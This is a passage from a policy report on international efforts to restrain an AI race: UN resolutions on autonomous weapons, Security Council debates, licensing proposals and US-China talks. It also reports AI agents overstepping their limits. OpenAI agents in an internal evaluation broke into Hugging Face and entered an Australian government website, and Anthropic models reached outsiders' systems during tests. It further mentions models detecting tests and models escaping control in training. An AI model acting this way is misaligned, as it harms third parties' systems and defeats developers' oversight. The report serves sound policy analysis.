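Russia opposed all five resolutions. Belarus, India and Mali also opposed the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons. In 2024, Belarus and North Korea opposed the resolution on autonomous weapons, and North Korea also opposed the one on military AI. In 2025, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and the United States opposed both resolutions, and Belarus opposed the one on autonomous weapons. China abstained on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2025.

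The most important change for an AI race was the reversal by the United States, which had supported the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues attribute it partly to the new administration, but also to geopolitical tension and objections to the text itself. The vote totals hardly changed, so the reversal is not apparent from the number of votes in favour alone.

In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved another resolution on autonomous weapons, with 163 states in favour (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The ICRC described the text as a call to negotiate an instrument. That is firmer than the 2025 resolution, which only urged CCW parties to complete their draft "with a view to future negotiations". However, a government risks little by voting for such a resolution. More than twice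 as many states backed it as had backed negotiations in the CCW talks a month earlier, although some of the difference reflects the Assembly's larger membership.

The resolutions on military AI cover intelligence analysis, cyber defence, logistics and help with military decisions, as well as autonomous weapons. In 2024 the Assembly asked Guterres to collect views on these uses. He received 31 submissions from member states, compared with 73 on autonomous weapons in a similar exercise that year. Bruun and colleagues take this as a sign that governments have less developed positions on the wider subject. In his June 2025 report Guterres recommended a dedicated process on military AI, and the Assembly responded by scheduling three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026.

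The work on autonomous weapons has reached a draft text, but it is narrower than the work on military AI, which is still at an early stage. Arms control treaties often limit how many systems a state may have or how capable they may be, but neither effort includes such a limit.

### Keeping people in charge of nuclear launch

Governments have come closest to agreeing on human control in the case of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, the United Kingdom and France told parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement is a treaty, and Russia was not part of either. In his 2025 report, Guterres asked all nuclear-armed states to agree to the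 same principle.

A promise not to let machines launch nuclear weapons is easier to make than a promise to give up autonomous drones. A leader has little to gain from letting a machine start a nuclear war, whatever the other side does, so a public commitment mostly confirms what each government already prefers. It may still help, because a state that suspects its rival of automating its launch system might be tempted to automate its own.

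Biden and Xi's promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the 2022 wording also covers actions that inform it. If an AI system reports an incoming attack and a president has ten minutes to respond, the president still decides but depends on that report. States' submissions to Guterres listed shorter decision times, miscalculation and unintended escalation among the dangers of military AI. Competition could make all three worse, since each side may want faster warning systems in response to the other's faster missiles. Outsiders cannot easily check any of this, because nuclear command systems are among a state's best-guarded secrets.

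### Could a weapons treaty slow an arms race?

Either side of a treaty on autonomous weapons could gain an edge by cheating, as in the drone scenario from *GT-HarmBench*, so the treaty would help only if each side could tell whether the other was complying. Compliance is hard to check because a drone that waits for a human command and one that attacks by itself may be the same machine with different software. An army could pass an inspection and install the autonomous software the same day.

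In the earlier two-player example, inspectors who caught only one violation in a hundred could not deter racing unless the penalty was more than 100 times the gain from racing. Investigators might learn more after an attack, from wreckage, recordings or captured equipment. The risk of being caught this way could deter a state from using a banned weapon routinely, but not from keeping the software ready for a major war.

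Violations of some rules would be easier to detect than violations of others. If a country broke a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, the pattern of casualties might provide evidence, and inspectors could examine weapons sold abroad. Russia and the United States also share an interest in keeping cheap autonomous drones away from terrorists, and they could cooperate on that without trusting each other's armed forces.

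Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it in a separate process outside the CCW, as governments did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Bruun and colleagues mention this route and negotiations in the General Assembly. Either would remove the veto. But Russia, China and the United States did not join the mine or cluster munitions treaties, and they would probably stay out of this one too.

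A treaty without Russia and the United States could still make autonomous weapons less acceptable and influence their allies, but its members may leave when they feel threatened. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all moved to leave the mine treaty because of the danger from Russia, which had never been bound by it. States that border a rival outside a treaty are the most likely to want the banned weapon. The CCW's slow process includes Russia and the United States, so it may do more to limit an arms race between great powers than a quick agreement without them, provided that it eventually produces an agreement.

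### A civilian model in military hands

None of these efforts would do much about AGI, since they apply to weapons and their uses, and companies develop general-purpose models as civilian products. Suppose a company trains a model that can interpret images, write software and make plans, and sells it to offices. An army then buys it. The CCW experts' working description would cover the model only at the last of these stages:

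| Stage | Within the description? |
|---|---|
| The company trains the model | No, because there is no weapon |
| The army uses it to write software and organise supplies | No, because it does not engage targets |
| It ranks possible targets and an officer approves each strike | Probably not, because a person intervenes |
| The army connects it to drones that find and attack targets alone | Yes, as part of the weapon |

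Even at the last stage, a CCW rule would apply to the drones and how the army uses them. It would not stop the company from training a more capable model, or the army from using that model to design weapons, break codes or plan a campaign. These uses could provide much of the military advantage that governments expect from AGI. A government could therefore comply with a strict treaty on autonomous weapons and still race to build AGI for its armed forces.

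This limit is partly deliberate, because many of the states that wrote to Guterres wanted rules on applications of AI, not on the technology itself. Such rules don't restrict civilian research, and they suit a technology with many harmless uses. They work less well if a model becomes dangerous before anyone applies it, for example by escaping its developer's control during training.

The UN's division of labour adds to the problem. Bruun and colleagues describe a clear separation between its work on military AI and its civilian work under the Global Digital Compact. In the example, the Scientific Panel could study whether the model obeys instructions but not what happens when an army connects it to drones. The CCW experts could study the drones but have no mandate to examine how the company trained the model. Diplomats in Geneva can still read the panel's findings on loss of control, but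 no UN body is responsible for following one system from training to military use.

Military purchasing is one way that rules on autonomous weapons could affect general AI models. If governments restored predictability and traceability to the CCW text, an army would need evidence of both before it could put a general model in a weapon, and the developer would have to produce that evidence to win the contract. Companies that sell to armed forces would then have a commercial reason to study how their models fail. The requirement would do less to slow those companies down, because a government in a hurry could waive its own tests.

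## Security Council debates on AI, 2023 to 2026

The UN divides military and civilian AI between different bodies, but the Security Council may take up any threat to international peace, whether an army or a company causes it. It can also bind every member state without waiting for each to ratify a treaty. The Council held formal meetings on AI in July 2023, December 2024, September 2025 and September 2026, and AI was a main subject of a wider debate on technology in November 2026. The Council appears to have adopted no resolution on frontier AI.

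### The first three meetings

The United Kingdom convened the first meeting, and its foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired it. China said AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. Guterres welcomed proposals for a new UN body on AI, with the IAEA as one possible model.

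The United States convened the second meeting, which Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired. Guterres pressed governments to agree on international guardrails. In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, Britain's deputy ambassador, James Kariuki, thanked the United States for its leadership in AI governance. At a Council meeting less than two years later, an American official rejected global governance of AI.

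President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea chaired the third meeting. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reports that Guterres renewed his call for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, and that members disagreed about whether AI governance should be central or national. WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword* reports that Greece's prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, wanted the Council to "rise to govern the age of AI", as it had once risen to the challenge of nuclear weapons.

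At that meeting, Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyansky, warned that trying to outpace geopolitical opponents without comparable work on safety could threaten humanity's existence, as an arms race could. But he also called the debate premature and complained that Western countries had too many seats on the Council, according to TASS's *Гонка ИИ может нести экзистенциальный риск для человечества*. Russia thus accepted that racing is dangerous but objected to a debate in the forum with the most power to restrain it.

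### What the company heads asked for in September 2026

France convened the fourth meeting on 23 September 2026, after a summer of security incidents. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists an earlier incident involving OpenAI's agents and four cases in which Anthropic's models reached outsiders' systems during tests. On 12 September, according to Vesti.az's *ООН*, Dario Amodei had called for a coordinated slowdown, which he thought could give companies one or two more years before models reached critical levels.

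Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that people could lose control of the future to AI, or that one person, company or country could use the most powerful models to impose its views on everyone else. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them with human intentions, monitor them and keep them safe. He asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing news of vulnerabilities.

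A company that strictly applied Altman's test for building a system might have to stop building highly autonomous ones, because the UN's Scientific Panel had found in July that reliable methods for controlling them were lacking. It matters a great deal who judges the evidence, because a developer in a race has a motive to judge its own evidence sufficient.

Amodei expected AI to amount to a "country of geniuses" in data centres within a year or two, perhaps sooner, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*. He said Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each system safe, but that the risks were too big for any one company to manage. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), he asked for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better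 evaluation and verification, and international reporting of serious incidents.

The ban on AI-designed biological weapons would be the easiest of these to agree on, partly because much of it is already law. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans its parties from developing such weapons by any means, and since 2004 the Council has required all states to outlaw them for terrorists and other non-state groups. A new agreement would add the most if it required developers to build safeguards into their models and test them. Verification would do more than the ban to slow a race, since it could show each government what its rival's models can do.

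Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Council that his company had used a Chinese AI model to defend itself against the attack because comparable American tools were more restricted, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He saw the biggest danger in the unequal distribution of powerful AI between attackers and defenders, large companies and everyone else, and strong and weak states, rather than in powerful AI itself.

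His example complicates the case for tight controls, because restrictions a developer places on its model to stop criminals may also hinder the people defending against them, who can then turn to a less careful supplier. But one defender's experience does not show that wider access would help defenders more than attackers. That depends on the model and on whether defenders can fix their systems before attackers find the same flaws.

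### Bengio's call for licences

Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, told the Council that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but have no convincing technical solutions. He acknowledged suspicions that the companies' warnings were a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour that summer. He rejected the companies' argument that they are trapped in a race. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said, calling the race a product of their own choices.

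Bengio and the companies are both partly right. Altman told the Council that OpenAI had unilaterally slowed development over safety concerns, so a temporary slowdown is possible. But a company that slowed down alone for long might lose customers and investors. Companies also cannot simply agree to slow down together, because American antitrust law may treat such an agreement as collusion, according to Kommersant's *Глава OpenAI Альтман выступит в Совбезе ООН с докладом по ИИ* (2026). Governments could remove that obstacle by permitting the agreement or by imposing the same limit on every company.

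Bengio called for licensing of frontier AI. A developer would have to satisfy a regulator before putting a system on the market, as a drug company does before it sells a new medicine. Under most laws, the regulator instead has to show that a product is dangerous before removing it from the market.

Licensing could change developers' incentives without fines. Suppose the regulator refuses a licence to a rushed model with probability p, and a refused developer earns nothing. Against a careful rival, racing in the prisoner's dilemma is then worth 4(1 − p) and being careful is worth 3, so being careful is better when p exceeds 1/4. Against a rival that races and gets its licence, racing is worth 2(1 − p) and being careful is worth 1, so p must exceed 1/2. The regulator would therefore need to stop only a little over half of rushed models. But this works only if the regulator controls the developer's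 whole market. An American licensing requirement would not stop a Chinese company from selling elsewhere, and an army might buy an unlicensed model anyway.

If developers needed a licence only to release a model, they could still train and use more powerful systems privately. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of an internal OpenAI evaluation, so a release licence might not have prevented the attack. Anthony Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, wants countries to require approval both before development and before release, and to bar companies from their markets if they fail basic safety requirements.

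Regulators would find it difficult to decide what evidence should earn a licence. If they demanded a guarantee that a system would stay under control, the panel's findings imply that no highly autonomous system could qualify, so licensing would amount to a ban on such systems. If they accepted less, they would have to decide how much risk of catastrophe to tolerate, using tests that some models can detect. Licensing could also favour established companies over newcomers.

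### Where the permanent members stood

The United States rejected any new global structure for controlling AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that a global regulator would not secure a prosperous future and that international dialogue must not "drift towards global governance". He argued that elected American representatives should make American rules, that other countries should do the same, and that nobody can govern a technology they don't understand. According to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*, he pointed to his government's existing work, including testing new capabilities with the leading laboratories and coordinating fixes for security flaws.

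His argument about accountability has some force, because voters cannot remove a global regulator. But it does not cover people harmed by another country's AI, who have no vote on that country's rules. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an agent from OpenAI, an American company, had entered an Australian government website in June and reached non-public files.

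The American position also gave Chinese officials little reason to trust that the United States would show restraint. The day before, Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States led China "by a lot" and would keep its lead, and that whoever won superintelligence would win overall.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted governments to form a consensus-based system of global governance as soon as possible, with technical standards and emergency measures, according to CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026). He accused some major powers, without naming them, of trying to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that China also wanted technology companies to accept public regulation. A consensus-based system would let China block any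 rule it disliked, so China gives up little by supporting one in principle, though this public position is still more reassuring than a promise to win the AI race.

France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting, argued that companies should develop AI capabilities no faster than people learn to understand, assess and control them. He also urged states to write common rules within the UN, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026) in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. His proposed limit on capabilities addresses the pace of development directly, but applying it would require a way to measure how far safety had fallen behind. Barrot also compared AI to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, just after Delangue had warned the Council that science-fiction images can frighten the public needlessly.

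Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the company heads that governments could not leave it to them to prevent disaster. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he called for rigorous testing of frontier models, government access to information about what companies are doing, and stronger defences against incidents. He wanted a single set of global principles and standards, and promised to make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, but it cannot legally bind them.

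Russia again objected to discussing AI in the Security Council. Its deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, argued that Africa, Asia and Latin America have too few seats on the Council, and that Western members might use it to impose a self-interested approach on everyone else. According to RAPSI's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026), he wanted specialised UN bodies to deal with cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, and each state to decide how people should control AI. He also thought it counterproductive to discuss AI only as a source of risk.

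Some elected members wanted the Council to do more. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, said that any technology affecting war, sovereignty and geopolitical stability was clearly within the Council's remit, and that the Council should not wait for a collapse before organising a collective defence. Two days after the meeting, the United States and China announced a separate bilateral dialogue on AI.

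### Guterres on the "uncontrolled race"

Guterres returned to the subject on 24 November, in a debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. He named three AI risks to peace and security: its use in war, the spread of falsehoods, and an "uncontrolled race" driven by commercial interests and geopolitical rivalry. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he told the Council that it had a special duty to stop competition over new technologies from destabilising peace, and that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities bore the greatest responsibility.

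The race he described was mainly a contest for resources. He said that demand for minerals, energy and water was worsening tensions between countries, and that most states had little say over technology that would shape their futures. This is a different problem from developers cutting safety tests, since a country could build all its data centres with renewable power and domestic minerals and still release models too early.

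His proposals addressed that second problem better than his description of the race did. He asked governments to agree on common baselines for frontier AI systems, shared methods for evaluating and verifying risks, and the safeguards those risks require. He also wanted a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with credible and independent oversight. Together, these measures could reduce the advantage of skipping tests.

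Guterres said that AI companies should be as accountable as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology. If AI were regulated like those industries, the rules could combine the kind of national licensing Bengio wants with international standards or inspections.

He wanted governments to pursue this cooperation through the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel, which may not deal with military AI. According to Yeni Şafak, he proposed other steps to address rivalry between armed forces, including direct communication channels to prevent misunderstandings and escalation. He also repeated his call for talks on an autonomous weapons treaty. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, said in the same debate that the UN Charter and existing international law remained as relevant as ever. In October he had again told the Council that Russia sees no need for extra restrictions on military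 AI, according to Mosregtoday's *Небензя*.

### What the Council could order

Before the Council can use its binding powers under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it must decide under Article 39 that a situation threatens the peace. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) finds that the implications of AI for this decision have not been fully worked out. The Council's founders had in mind states whose actions others could identify, but an AI incident may involve a private company and a system whose behaviour is hard to trace.

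Under the Charter, the Security Council can declare a threat to peace even when there is no aggressor. In 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. It could say the same of AI that might escape human control, or of algorithms whose interactions might start a war, an example a European diplomat gave Reuters before the September meeting.

The Council could order every state to regulate its own developers. It did something similar in Resolution 1540 of 2004, which obliges all states to adopt and enforce laws against non-state groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A resolution on AI could require states to license training runs above a certain size, report serious incidents and secure the most dangerous models against theft. A committee of the Council could review their reports. The committee for Resolution 1540 cannot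 inspect or punish states, so a new one would need stronger powers to give rival states much assurance.

Article 34 also lets the Council investigate any situation that might cause international friction, and Chapter VII lets it require a state to admit inspectors, as it did with Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. In 2015, it set up a joint investigation with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. After an AI accident, the Council could demand a company's records through the company's home government, which the Scientific Panel cannot do. If the state refused, the Council could impose trade restrictions or other sanctions, and might cut off the state's supply of advanced chips.

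### Why there is no resolution

The veto is the main obstacle to Council action on AI, and it applies to investigations as well as sanctions. Russia ended the inquiry into chemical weapons attacks in Syria in 2017 by vetoing its renewal. The United States could block any order to hand over OpenAI's records, and China could likewise protect its own companies. The decision to hold a meeting is procedural, so it needs nine votes and cannot be vetoed. The Council could therefore discuss AI in 2025 and 2026 despite Russia's objections, but Russia could have vetoed any rules.

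The NYU paper concludes that even a dedicated Council body or agenda item on AI would need more consensus among the permanent members than exists, and that those developing military AI would resist its regulation. It recommends adapting existing tools, for example by holding regular expert briefings and having UN investigators track AI-enabled violations in particular conflicts. These measures could improve the Council's understanding of AI, but they would not limit frontier development.

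The veto also makes the Council's penalties unreliable. In the prisoner's dilemma, an authority that catches a share p of racers and always imposes a penalty F deters racing when pF exceeds 1. If it punishes only a fraction v of those it catches, pvF must exceed 1. For example, if it catches half of violators and punishes one in five of those, the penalty has to exceed 10 instead of 2. The United States and China can veto their own punishment, so for them v is close to zero and no penalty would deter them.

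The NYU paper describes another way for the Council to influence states. Council debates amplify ideas such as meaningful human control of weapons, and states that repeat an idea often enough, and treat it as a legal duty, can help turn it into customary law. But this takes a long time, and a state that consistently objects while a custom forms is generally not bound by it. American and Russian diplomats have been putting their objections on record.

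### Binding everyone except the permanent members

The best case for using the Council assumes that the United States and China first agree on terms. A Council resolution could then bind every other country to those terms at once, so developers could not escape them by moving abroad. A resolution would also be harder to leave than a treaty. If it has no expiry date, it stays in force until the Council ends it, and any permanent member can veto that decision, so neither the United States nor China could legally leave on its own.

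That same permanence would entrench the leading powers. The resolution could bind 193 countries, but the Council could enforce it only against those without a veto. The United States and China might cap training runs at a level their own companies had already passed, which would keep newcomers behind them. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty created a similar hierarchy, since the five states it allows to keep nuclear weapons are also the Council's permanent members. Those states promised to pursue disarmament in return, but many other parties complain that they have not kept that promise.

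Russia's version of the objection is less convincing, because Russia can veto anything the West tries to impose on it through the Council. It wants to keep weapons talks in a Geneva forum where it can also block decisions. India, Brazil and Nigeria have better reason to worry, since they have no permanent seat and might want to build frontier models one day.

They could ask for fairer terms, such as a resolution that applied the same limits to the permanent members, let independent inspectors report publicly on all of them, and expired unless the Council renewed it. An expiry date would help countries that feared a permanent hierarchy, but it would also give Washington and Beijing a regular chance to resume the race.

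## What the United States and China have proposed

A Security Council rule or a treaty could restrain the AI race only if the United States and China consented to it. In 2024 each backed the other's resolution on AI in the General Assembly. The United States has since turned against international rules, and China has started building its own AI organisation. In September 2026 they agreed to keep talking about AI risks, but neither has offered to limit how fast its companies develop frontier models.

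### The two resolutions of 2024

The United States led the General Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI, which China co-sponsored and the Assembly adopted on 21 March 2024. On 1 July the Assembly adopted a resolution led by China and supported by the United States. Both resolutions are non-binding and passed without a vote.

| | American text, March 2024 | Chinese text, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
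| Main aim | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI that supports sustainable development | Help for developing countries to build and use AI |
| Main requests | Safeguards, testing before release, respect for human rights | Training, shared technology, an open and non-discriminatory business environment |
| Co-sponsors | More than 120 | More than 140 |
| Scope | Civilian AI | Civilian AI |

Neither resolution deals with competition that leads developers to cut their testing. The American text comes closer because it encourages thorough testing before release, which racing discourages. But it does not require this testing, and governments did not discuss what a careful company should do if its rival skipped it.

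China's request for a "non-discriminatory" business environment can easily be read as a criticism of American limits on chip exports. China was asking for fewer obstacles to AI development abroad, which would help poorer countries but also help Chinese companies catch up. Both governments could accept each other's wording in 2024 because doing so required no concessions from either.

### Why Washington rejects international rules

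Under Donald Trump, the United States has rejected central control of AI by international bodies and voted against appointing the UN's Scientific Panel. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump told leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). He said AI was almost completely good but had some bad elements that need careful management.

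After the summit he said he was open to "reasonable" regulation, as long as it did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), an Epoch Times article, reports that he added that he and Xi Jinping both wanted moderate regulation for safety. On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI), according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). American officials now use SI for AI of any kind, so a US government statement about SI is not necessarily about AI that surpasses people.

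Trump's main reason for opposing international regulation is that it could hold the United States back in its race with China. This is a good argument against rules that bind only Americans. A rule that slowed both countries equally would leave the American lead roughly unchanged, so the argument against such a rule assumes that China would refuse or break it. Inspections could test that assumption, but the administration has not proposed any.

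Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in talks with China, gives a second reason. He told CNBC that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models, and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. Better models may well help defenders, but the best-known incidents of 2026 involved American systems, including the OpenAI agents that entered an Australian government website. OpenAI was at the frontier when those agents got out, so a lead over China does not protect against this kind of accident.

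At home, the US government relies on voluntary cooperation. In June 2026 Trump signed an order under which developers may give federal agencies up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release. As Tanner and colleagues note, the order expressly states that it does not create a mandatory licence or permit. The order also does not specify what officials should do during the 30 days beyond deciding whether it covers the model. A separate federal centre has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release, but it is unclear whether the two arrangements will be connected.

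The United States prefers to work abroad through coalitions of willing countries. Its Pax Silica initiative, launched in December 2025, aims to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare earths. By the end of June 2026 it had 24 signatories, and 34 other countries had joined the United States in a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. Pax Silica has no safety rules, and so far it strengthens one side of the race. In principle, a group that controlled most of the chip supply could adopt such rules and refuse chips to developers that ignored them.

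### The accord of 29 September 2026

On the day he renamed the technology, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It provides for each company to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. He called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

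The accord includes an outside auditor, which the G7's reporting scheme lacks. Rivals would learn more from an audit if the auditor published its findings and could examine models still in development. If the findings stayed inside the company, the audit might improve the company's management but would give competitors no reason to slow down.

The list of signatories is also valuable because it includes Meta and xAI, which have never reported under the G7 scheme, alongside their main American rivals. However, no Chinese company signed, and audits of other American firms do not reassure an American firm that fears a Chinese competitor.

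### China's initiative and its new organisation

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In it, China asks governments to keep AI under human control, test systems and grade them by risk, and give developing countries a bigger say. China also supports discussions within the UN on creating an international institution for AI, and asks all countries, especially major powers, to be prudent in developing military AI.

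The Initiative treats rivalry mainly as a problem of exclusion, and it does not call for developers to slow down. China opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, as well as technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. These phrases describe American export controls as Beijing sees them. A country that is behind has an interest in this view, since removing the controls would let it race faster.

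In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and Xi promoted it at that year's APEC summit. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish it. Tanner and colleagues report that its headquarters will tentatively be in Shanghai, and that officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation. At the same conference, China's planning agency released an action plan for AI cooperation in eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security governance.

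Chinese officials describe the organisation as a supplement to the UN, whereas Tanner and colleagues think China wants to build an alternative. Both could be right. The organisation would supplement the UN if it trained officials and shared models with poorer countries, which the UN has failed to fund. But if it also wrote technical standards, its members might adopt Chinese ones before the UN had agreed on any, and it could then become an alternative.

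The Chinese organisation has the same weakness as Pax Silica as a means of restraining a race. The United States and China have each gathered partners without the other, and a safety standard that only one group follows does not reassure the other group. The Chinese organisation might still influence Chinese developers if its members insisted on tests before buying their models, but nothing in its stated purpose suggests that they plan to.

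### From Geneva to an incident channel

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China wanted to use the talks to stabilise relations as a whole, while the United States wanted to manage particular security risks. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials.

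The channel did not continue under the next American president, mainly because of how it was staffed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reports that Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks at their meeting in May 2026. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first round in September, alongside talks on trade. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive.

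According to ThePrint, a source told Reuters that Washington feared a future Chinese model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos, and wanted to raise alleged Chinese distillation of American models. Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs, which can be a cheap way to copy its abilities. If the country in the lead expects its rival to copy each new model, it has less to gain from rushing, but also less confidence that it would keep its lead if it paused.

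Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later, and each government published its own account, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. China's State Council described the same two measures but called the first the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House said the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text did not use it.

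Neither text defines an incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would respond on each side. The channel would be most useful if one country's agents broke into the other's infrastructure. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher cited in the same article, points out that neither government has a clear way to assure the other that such a break-in was not deliberate.

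A Chinese negotiator gave a fuller agenda to 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster. The account's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists three subjects for November: common grades of risk, rules for reporting incidents, and a wider exchange that would include more countries' views. The reporting rules would cover which events to report, how quickly, and what happens to a side that fails to report. Bessent's agenda, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), was to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command.

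Common tests and shared accident reports could indirectly help to restrain a race. But a government that reports losing control of a model reveals how capable the model is and how weak its safeguards are, so it has a motive to stay silent unless the other side is likely to find out anyway.

Preparations for the next round were under way by 10 November. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had scheduled the round for 27 November. It is uncertain whether they met that day.

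### What the Shenzhen meeting added

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the APEC summit, and the next day Bessent announced an understanding on military AI. He first described it as a rule that people should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and then as a rule that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The first version would cover every drone strike, while the second would exclude small strikes. Neither government has said what counts as major.

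The Chinese account is more general. Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's foreign ministry did not mention specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

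If both leaders meant it, the understanding is broader than the one Xi reached with Joe Biden in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also much easier to satisfy without changing anything. If a general approves an operation and a thousand drones then choose their own targets, a human was involved in launching the operation, as Bessent requires, but not in any of the individual attacks.

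Both militaries have reasons to choose the looser reading. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. He warned that without defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on its recommendations. Frudd reports that US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to expand the use of AI and drones.

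The Shenzhen meeting changed little about the wider AI race. The two sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump told reporters that they had agreed on some "joint guardrails". Bessent said that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition and that the United States must stay ahead.

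The dispute over chips had worsened on 16 November, three days before the meeting, when the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Export controls can slow a rival without its consent, and a wider lead might allow the United States to be more careful. But the controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, which foreign inspectors would find harder to monitor than imports from a few known suppliers.

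### Two parties or 193?

One argument for a deal between the United States and China is that they hold 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. Such a deal would cover most of the AI race even if no other country joined, and no treaty could restrain the race without them. The two countries could also negotiate faster than 193 governments, most of which have other priorities.

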